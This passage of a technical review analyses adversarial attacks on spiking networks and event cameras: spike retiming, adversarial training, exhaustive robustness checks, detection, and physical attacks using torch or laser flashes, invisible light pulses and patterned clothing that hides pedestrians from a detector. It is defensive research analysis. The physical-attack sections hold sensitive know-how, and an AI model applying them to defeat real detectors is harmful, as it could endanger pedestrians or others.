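| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet18 | 2,000 | 42.0% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet18 | 4,000 | 80.0% | 93.0% | 100% |

Retiming has the higher success rate in five of the eight rows, but each moved spike counts once even though it can change two cells. Comparing 2,000 moves with 4,000 flips is therefore fairer. On that comparison, retiming succeeds on 67.9% of gesture recordings with ResNet18, against 91.2% for the sparse dynamic attack, and on 42% of CIFAR10-DVS recordings, against 100%. On N-MNIST, 200 moves succeed on 78.9% of recordings and 400 flips on 98.8%.

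Moving spikes keeps its lead over flipping them only on VGGSNN, at 87.2% to 85.0%. Any 2,000 moves can also be made with at most 4,000 flips, so the best possible flipping attack must do at least as well, and the lead must come from the search. The 85.0% is also uncertain, because a later test in the same paper gives the sparse dynamic attack 100% success on this network at this budget. The comparison does show that an attacker can do a great deal of damage without changing the number of spikes at any pixel.

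The later test used noise filters, including one that smooths a recording over neighbouring time bins and has a 10% chance of being switched on for each recording. This filter reduced the sparse dynamic attack's success rate from 100% to 35.5%, but retiming's only from 98.5% to 97.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that retiming survives filtering better. But a filter that acts on about a tenth of the recordings can't by itself undo two thirds of the attacks. The random filter probably ran during the attack and disrupted the search for flips, in which case the result is little evidence of how well finished attacks survive filtering.

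### Training against retiming

Adversarial training with retimed recordings greatly reduces clean accuracy. On binary gesture grids, VGGSNN's clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 48.3% when Yu and colleagues trained it against a total shift of 8,000, and its accuracy under that attack was still only 6.3%. Training against a maximum shift of one bin reduced clean accuracy to 22.9%.

The results on integer grids look less impressive when compared with those of the undefended network. The middle column below is calculated from that network's clean accuracy and the attack success rates.

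| Total shift allowed | Ordinary training | Trained against a total shift of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 68.8% |
| 2,000 | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| 4,000 | 64.6% | 61.8% |
| 8,000 | 42.7% | 54.5% |

The defence helps only at the largest budget. At budgets of 2,000 and 4,000, the undefended network classifies more attacked recordings correctly, because its accuracy without an attack is 26 points higher.

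The defended network's scores may also be too high. Its accuracy rises from 40.6% to 43.4% as the largest allowed shift grows from one bin to three, which could not happen if the attack's search were perfect.

Training against time shifts protected a network from retiming attacks better than training against ordinary L1 attacks on the event counts. Yu and colleagues trained one network each way, using Croce and Hein's method for the attacks on counts. Both networks had a clean accuracy of about 69%. Averaged over nine retiming budgets, attacks succeeded 20.1% of the time on the network trained with time shifts and 36.7% of the time on the one trained with changed counts.

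### Are the shifts as small as sensor noise?

Yu and colleagues say that retiming is realistic because event camera timestamps are noisy, and that their attack stays within this uncertainty. But they give no measurement of the noise, and the bin widths make the claim hard to accept.

An N-MNIST recording lasts about 300 milliseconds, so each of ten equal bins covers 30 milliseconds. Gesture recordings are much longer. Dipu and colleagues divide each one into 160 slots and report an average shift of 42.46 milliseconds when every moved event goes one slot, so ten equal bins would last about 0.68 seconds each. Yu and colleagues cite an event camera with a latency of 15 microseconds, and a gesture bin is about 45,000 times longer than that. Latency is only a rough guide to jitter, because it is the delay before an event appears and jitter is the variation in that delay. But even if jitter reached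 several milliseconds in dim light, it would be a tiny fraction of a gesture bin.

An event that arrives just before the edge of a bin needs only a very small delay to move into the next one. If events fall evenly within each bin and noise can shift each by at most 1 millisecond, about 7% of N-MNIST events and 0.3% of gesture events are close enough to an edge to cross it. For N-MNIST, 7% is close to the smallest budget tested, 200 spikes, but the attacker would have to use those events. A binary cell also empties only if all its events leave. An attack limited to such small shifts might work on N-MNIST, but the published attack can pick any spike and, under two of its budgets, move it by up to nine bins.

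Dipu and colleagues reran the version of the attack that limits the number of moved spikes on their finer gesture grid. It fooled a convolutional SNN on every recording, with an average shift of 277 milliseconds. The average shift was at most 100 milliseconds on only 0.4% of recordings. The attack wasn't designed to keep shifts short, so this doesn't prove that short shifts would fail.

Their own attack is better evidence, because it keeps each event within its original time window. On gestures, where windows average 340 milliseconds, moving 10% of the events fooled the convolutional SNN 81.6% of the time. On N-MNIST, where windows are 20 milliseconds, moving 10% of the events fooled a similar network only 4.1% of the time. The datasets differ in other ways, and timing matters less for digits, but the result doesn't support the idea that jitter-sized shifts are enough.

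Real jitter is also random. When Dipu and colleagues shifted randomly chosen gesture events by distances drawn from those the attack used, the success rate was 0.6%, compared with 81.6% for the attack itself. Ordinary sensor noise of that size would hardly affect the network, so tests with random jitter can't show how the network would respond to an attacker.

### Trying every small shift

For very small budgets, a computer can check every possible attack. Seong and colleagues did this in 2024 for networks with time-to-first-spike coding, in which each input neuron fires exactly once. Their budget is the total shift of the input spikes, as in the retiming attack, but measured in steps of a five-step encoding.

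The first method describes the network and the budget as logical and arithmetic constraints. A program called an SMT solver then either finds an attack that satisfies them or proves that none exists. The second method, direct counterexample search, generates each permitted input, runs the network on it and stops at the first error. The table gives results for 14 images per dataset and a total shift of 1, meaning one spike moves by one step.

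| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Robust | Not robust | Solver, average for robust images | Direct search, average for robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 11 | 3 | 2,660 s | 0.16 s |
| MNIST | 20 | 12 | 2 | about 17,000 s | 0.17 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 3 | 11 | 3,074 s | 0.18 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 5 | 9 | about 14,000 s | 0.17 s |

Moving a single spike by one time step was enough to change the network's answer for 25 of the 56 image-network pairs. The networks were tiny and inaccurate (59% and 79% accuracy for the two sizes), and one step is a fifth of the time axis, so the finding may not extend to larger networks.

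Direct search is fast because the budget is small. A 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 input spikes. Ignoring the ends of the time axis, there are 1,569 inputs within a total shift of 1, about 1.2 million within 2 and about 250 billion within 4. A total shift of 2,000 on a gesture recording allows far too many inputs to search directly.

Seong and colleagues also prove that their time-shift budget permits far fewer inputs than an equal budget of spike flips under rate coding. Having fewer inputs to check explains some of the savings in computing time. But delaying a spike by one step and flipping a spike are different changes, so a network that withstands a given number of delay steps isn't necessarily as well protected as one that withstands the same number of flips.

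In an October 2026 study, Dikmen checked a much larger network and recorded every outcome instead of stopping at the first error. The network recognises 35 spoken commands from the output of a simulated cochlea, stored as event counts in 5-millisecond bins. For each of 100 recordings, Dikmen moved one event at a time to a neighbouring bin in the same frequency channel. Unlike Yu and colleagues, Dikmen allowed the event to join others already in that bin. This gave 725,070 altered inputs, each with a total shift of 1.

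The network classified 84 of the original recordings correctly. A random move in each recording would raise the expected accuracy from 84.00% to 84.54%, because some moves correct errors. An attacker who chooses the move can cause errors in 13 of the 84 recordings, leaving 71 correct. Five recordings account for 93% of the harmful moves.

The full map can show what a faster search would miss. Dikmen ranked the moves using surrogate gradients, but finding a harmful move for all 13 recordings still required testing 73% of the moves for the correctly classified recordings. A gradient attack may succeed on recordings with many harmful moves and miss those with only a few, which is another reason to treat the success rates of Yu and colleagues as lower limits.

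Testing such small changes also requires checking the software. In the public code for this network, reversing the order of recordings within a batch changed 531 of 9,981 predictions without any attack. Dikmen traced this to a step that mixed data from different recordings, and ran the main test on one recording at a time.

### When a time shift is visible

Yu and colleagues present retiming as stealthy because it leaves the number of events at each pixel unchanged, which is true over the whole recording. They also say that the attack doesn't change the statistics of individual frames, which is wrong, because moving a spike to another bin removes it from one frame and adds it to another. The attack's tendency to delay brightening events and advance darkening ones could produce a regular pattern in the frame counts.

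Dipu and colleagues (September 2026) argue that an attack is hidden only relative to a particular representation of the events. They compared five attacks on gesture recordings using $D_A$, their measure of change in coarse time windows. Their own attack, Null, succeeded on 81.4% of recordings with no change in the counts. The other four, including Yu and colleagues' attack, never succeeded without a visible change. Yu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 23% of recordings if the observer ignored changes of up to 19% of the event count, and on 62% if the observer ignored changes of up to 20%.

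Dipu and colleagues calibrated a detector on clean recordings. It recognised Yao and colleagues' direct event attack fairly well but did little better than chance against Yu and colleagues' attack, even though the coarse counts contained evidence of both.

When Dipu and colleagues drew the window widths at random, about 97.5% of the draws revealed changes made by Null. In a separate simulation, a detector given the random widths scored an attacked recording higher than a clean one at least 97% of the time, with the exact rate depending on how much the widths varied. A detector designed for regular windows performed at chance.

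## Attacks through the sensor with light and clothing

All the attacks described so far alter an image or data that a camera has already recorded. The universal patches that ran on the Speck2b chip were also sent to it as recorded events, bypassing its camera. An attacker with no access to the data can shine a light at the camera or change what is in front of it, so that the camera produces the adversarial events. The published attacks of this kind set no L1 budget, but we can estimate the number of events for some of them.

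### What an event pixel allows

After an event pixel fires, it does not respond to changes for a short dead time. It then measures the next change in log brightness from a new reference, which is usually close to the brightness that triggered the last event, according to *Exploiting Alternating DVS Shot Noise Event Pair Statistics to Reduce Background Activity* (2023). The pixel responds only to relative change, as *Unraveling the paradox of intensity-dependent DVS pixel noise* (2021) explains, so doubling a dim light has in principle the same effect as doubling a bright one.

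With a threshold of 0.2, a pixel whose brightness gradually doubles fires three events, at 22%, 49% and 82% above the starting level. When the light fades again, the pixel fires about three events of the opposite sign. If the light jumps up within the dead time, the pixel misses part of the change and may fire only once.

A flickering light can add many events in one place, but a steady light produces only one burst. Getting events of only one sign is harder, because a light that only brightens would have to become 55 times brighter to trigger 20 events at a pixel, and about 22,000 times brighter to trigger 50. A pulse that ends within the dead time might avoid the darkening events, because the pixel would not be responding when the light went off.

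Light can also suppress events, though not selectively. Suppose an edge passes a pixel and doubles its brightness from 1 to 2 units, which triggers three events. If glare in the lens adds 10 units throughout, the brightness rises only from 11 to 12. Its logarithm changes by 0.09, which is too little to make the pixel fire. A lamp that lights the whole scene does not have this effect, because it brightens both sides of the edge by the same factor. To delete one chosen event, the attacker would have to cancel a brightness change at a single pixel as it happened.

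Precise timing is also difficult, especially in poor light. *v2e* (2020), a program that converts video into realistic camera events, simulated a pixel as edges passed it. The pixel produced about five events per edge in moderate light. With a tenth of that light, it produced about two, and their timing was less regular.

### A torch and a laser pointer

In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) aimed ordinary lights at an event camera and passed the recordings to a spiking network. This was a backdoor attack, in which the attacker also tampers with the training data. They added simulated flashes to some DVS-Gesture recordings and gave those recordings a false label, so the network learned to output that label whenever it received a flash.

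They then recorded four people making the same gestures, 89 times without a flash and 78 times with one. The flash came from either a household torch 20 centimetres from the sensor or a red laser pointer. The torch didn't work at greater distances because its beam spread too much, but the laser worked equally well from every position they tried.

The backdoor worked best when the simulated flashes used in training contained events of both signs and covered three of the recording's 16 frames. Real flashes then produced the attacker's label 97.86% of the time. Networks trained on flashes of a single sign reached only 38% to 66%, because most real flashes contained both. The team left out one digital trigger, a patch with no events, because a light source cannot reproduce it.

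These success rates depend on the poisoned training, but the team also tested the flashes on a network without a backdoor, which is closer to an ordinary adversarial attack. This network classified 76.40% of the normal recordings correctly and 61.53% of those with a flash. The gap of about 15 points is roughly twice its standard error, and the two sets contain different performances of the gestures. The team had not optimised the flashes to mislead this network, so a better-designed light signal might reduce accuracy further.

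The simulated flash is very large by the standards of digital attacks. It fills every pixel in both sign channels for three frames, which changes up to 98,304 cells, or 19% of the grid. That is over 120 times the 800 flips that *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* used to fool a gesture network on 52% of recordings. Riaño and colleagues don't report how many events the physical flashes triggered, so the number may be higher or lower.

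### Pulses that people cannot see

*Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* describes an attack that uses light pulses meant to go unnoticed. A group at Ben-Gurion University presented the attack in September 2025 and tailored the pulses to sparse, discrete event data. The abstract reports high success rates but gives no figures, and it does not specify the light source, the pulse length or who would fail to notice the pulses.

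*Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Stein, Hazan and Stern, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, tests a similar attack on ordinary cameras against an image classifier. It defines a pulsed light as invisible if its peaks are strong enough to dazzle the camera but its average intensity is too weak for a bystander to notice. A Ben-Gurion University seminar notice (2025) lists Adrian Stern, who co-wrote that paper, as the adviser on the event-camera attack and Ido Avrahami as its presenter.

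The method works because the eye averages light over a much longer time than the camera does. If the source has intensity $I_{\text{source}}$ while it is on and is on for a fraction $D$ of the time, the eye perceives

$$I_{\text{eye}} = D\cdot I_{\text{source}}.$$

The fraction $D$ is called the duty cycle. Stein and colleagues assume a peak of 50 milliwatts per square centimetre at the camera, so a duty cycle of 0.5% gives an average of 0.25 milliwatts per square centimetre. They calculate that this average hides the source from anyone more than 10 degrees away from the line between it and the camera, however dark the background. Closer to that line, the limit on the average is stricter and also depends on the background light and the observer's age. A lower duty cycle hides the source better but makes the attack less effective.

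The attack uses the rolling shutter of an ordinary camera, which reads an image row by row, so each pulse of light produces a bright stripe. An event camera has no rolling shutter, so the stripe patterns would not appear, but the limit on what a bystander can see would still apply.

A pulse train can meet that limit and still add a large number of events to a recording. At 100 pulses per second, a duty cycle of 0.5% allows pulses of 50 microseconds. If 1,000 lit pixels respond fast enough to fire once each per pulse, the light adds 100,000 events per second, or 600,000 over a six-second gesture. That is nearly twice the 319,200 events that Yao and colleagues report for an average DVS-Gesture recording. A program that counts events would detect the added light immediately, although a bystander would not see it.

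### Clothing that hides a pedestrian

An attack with clothing needs no light source, because the wearer's movement changes the brightness at each pixel. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, designed a black-and-white pattern that stops a detector from finding its wearer. The detector, RVT, is a recurrent vision transformer and not a spiking network, so the results show what clothing can do to an event recording but not how a spiking network would respond.

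The attack is white-box and runs through a simulated camera. A small network generates a grid of black and white blocks, and the software wraps this texture around a moving 3D model of a person, leaving out the head, feet and fingers. The software renders the movement as video and computes the number of events at each pixel by dividing the change in log brightness between frames by a threshold of 0.2. The detector, RVT, receives these events in ten time bins. Every stage has a usable gradient, so the software can calculate how the texture affects the detector's confidence and adjust the blocks to lower it. It uses an approximate gradient for the choice between black and white, much as a surrogate gradient replaces the derivative of a spike.

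Lin and colleagues optimised the texture on 114,173 body poses, varying the camera's angle and the person's size, and tested it on 10,323 others. For the physical test, they printed the pattern on paper, assembled it into an outfit, and used a real event camera to record people wearing it. The table gives the share of sequences in which the detector missed the person. That share depends heavily on the confidence threshold a detection must exceed to be reported.

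| Confidence threshold | Simulated, random pattern | Simulated, optimised pattern | Indoors, two ordinary outfits | Indoors, paper outfit | Outdoors, paper outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.25 | 4.7% | 63.1% | 4.3%, 0.0% | 74.3% | 46.0% |

The pattern clearly still works when made in paper rather than simulated. A defender could lower the threshold and recover most of the missed people, but would have to accept more false alarms. Average precision, which measures how well a detector finds people without false alarms, was 0.0% for the paper outfit indoors at every threshold. It was 9% to 19% for the ordinary outfits, compared with 40% to 51% for plain white or black clothing in simulation, so the detector already performed poorly on these recordings. The outdoor figure of 46.0% is hard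 to interpret because there is no ordinary outfit to compare it with.

It is also unclear how much the optimisation contributes. The random pattern has 60 × 60 texture-pixel blocks, whereas the best optimised one has 10 × 10 blocks. An optimised pattern with the larger blocks hid the person in 8.0% of sequences, only 3 percentage points more than the random one. Nearly all of the remaining gain came with the smaller blocks, which create more edges and probably more events. Testing a random pattern with 10 × 10 blocks would show whether the arrangement matters or whether any checked pattern that fine would work as well.

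Placing the pattern only on the legs hid the person in 21.9% of the simulated sequences, compared with 4.7% for the upper body and 1.2% for the arms. Legs swing widely when a person walks, so a pattern on them sweeps across many pixels.

The paper gives no event counts, but its threshold allows a rough estimate. If white paper reflects 80% of the light and black ink 5%, a pixel that changes from one to the other can fire up to 13 times. If the patterned clothing covers 3,000 camera pixels and its blocks are arranged at random, about half of those pixels change colour when the wearer moves sideways by one block's width, which gives up to 19,500 events. A small movement could therefore produce more than 20 times as many events as the 800-flip budget allows.

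### Area, brightness, frequency and distance

For a flashing light, the same pixel rule gives an upper limit on the number of added events. Let the light reach $A$ pixels and flash $f$ times per second for $T$ seconds, raising the brightness from $I$ to $I+\Delta I$ each time. With a threshold of $\theta$ for both signs, and ignoring noise,

$$N \le 2AfT\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1+\Delta I/I)}{\theta}\right\rfloor.$$

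The brackets mean rounding down, and the factor of 2 is there because each flash has a rise and a fall. The dead time sets a second limit. For example, a pixel with a dead time of 1 millisecond cannot fire more than 1,000 times per second.

This limit grows in proportion to the lit area and the flash frequency, but only logarithmically with brightness. Ten flashes in one second that each double the brightness of 100 pixels add at most 6,000 events. Lighting ten times as many pixels raises the maximum to 60,000, while adding ten times as much light to the original pixels raises it to 22,000.

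Distance weakens a light attack because a spreading beam fades with the square of the distance. A torch that adds 100 times the background light at 20 centimetres adds an amount equal to the background at 2 metres, enough for three events per rise. At 6 metres it adds 11%, which is below the threshold, so the pixel does not fire. For clothing, the limit is the camera's resolution. With the 12-millimetre lens that Lin and colleagues used and pixels 18.5 micrometres wide, a block of 2 centimetres spans about four pixels at 3 metres but only one at 13 metres. Farther away, each pixel averages black and white into grey, and the contrast that triggers events fades.

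### Why a norm on events fits badly

An L1 budget of 800 events would exclude a flash across the whole view, even though anyone with a torch can produce one at close range. It would still allow 800 single events at scattered pixels, each at a chosen millisecond, which no lamp can produce. Raising the budget enough to include the flash would also admit an enormous number of impossible recordings.

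Other norms capture parts of the physical limit. On an integer grid, the dead time works like an L-infinity limit on the final count in each cell. With a dead time of 1 millisecond, for example, a 30-millisecond bin can hold about 30 events per pixel. The lit area limits how many pixels change, which is an L0 limit over positions. Neither norm describes how the events depend on one another. All the lit pixels respond to the same flash, and brightening usually comes before darkening.

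Depending on the type of grid, the L1 size may also not reflect how strong the light was. If a light reaches 100 pixels, a binary grid with ten bins and two signs has only 2,000 cells for those pixels. Once the flicker has filled those cells, flashing faster adds events to the recording but doesn't increase the L1 size on the grid.

Measures of image similarity do no better. Riaño and colleagues changed every pixel in the first frame of each recording by inserting a flash of both signs, yet the altered recordings had an average structural similarity of 0.95 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The flash was easy to detect by measuring the variation among pixel values within each frame, because a frame in which all pixels hold the same value has almost no variation.

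The size of a clothing perturbation is defined only relative to a clean recording. A second recording of the same person in ordinary clothes would also differ for other reasons, because nobody walks exactly the same way twice. A simulation avoids this problem by rendering the same movement with the ordinary texture and the adversarial pattern. The L1 distance between the two event grids would then measure the effect of the clothing, including any events that the pattern removes.

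A budget can instead apply to what the attacker controls. Stein and colleagues do this for ordinary cameras by penalising the number of light pulses, which is an L0 measure on the pulse sequence rather than the image. They also average over possible starting times, because the attacker does not know when the camera begins an exposure. Such averaging would also suit an event camera, where the attacker does not know when the software begins a time bin. For clothing, the budget would apply to block size, dye contrast and the share of the body that the pattern covers.
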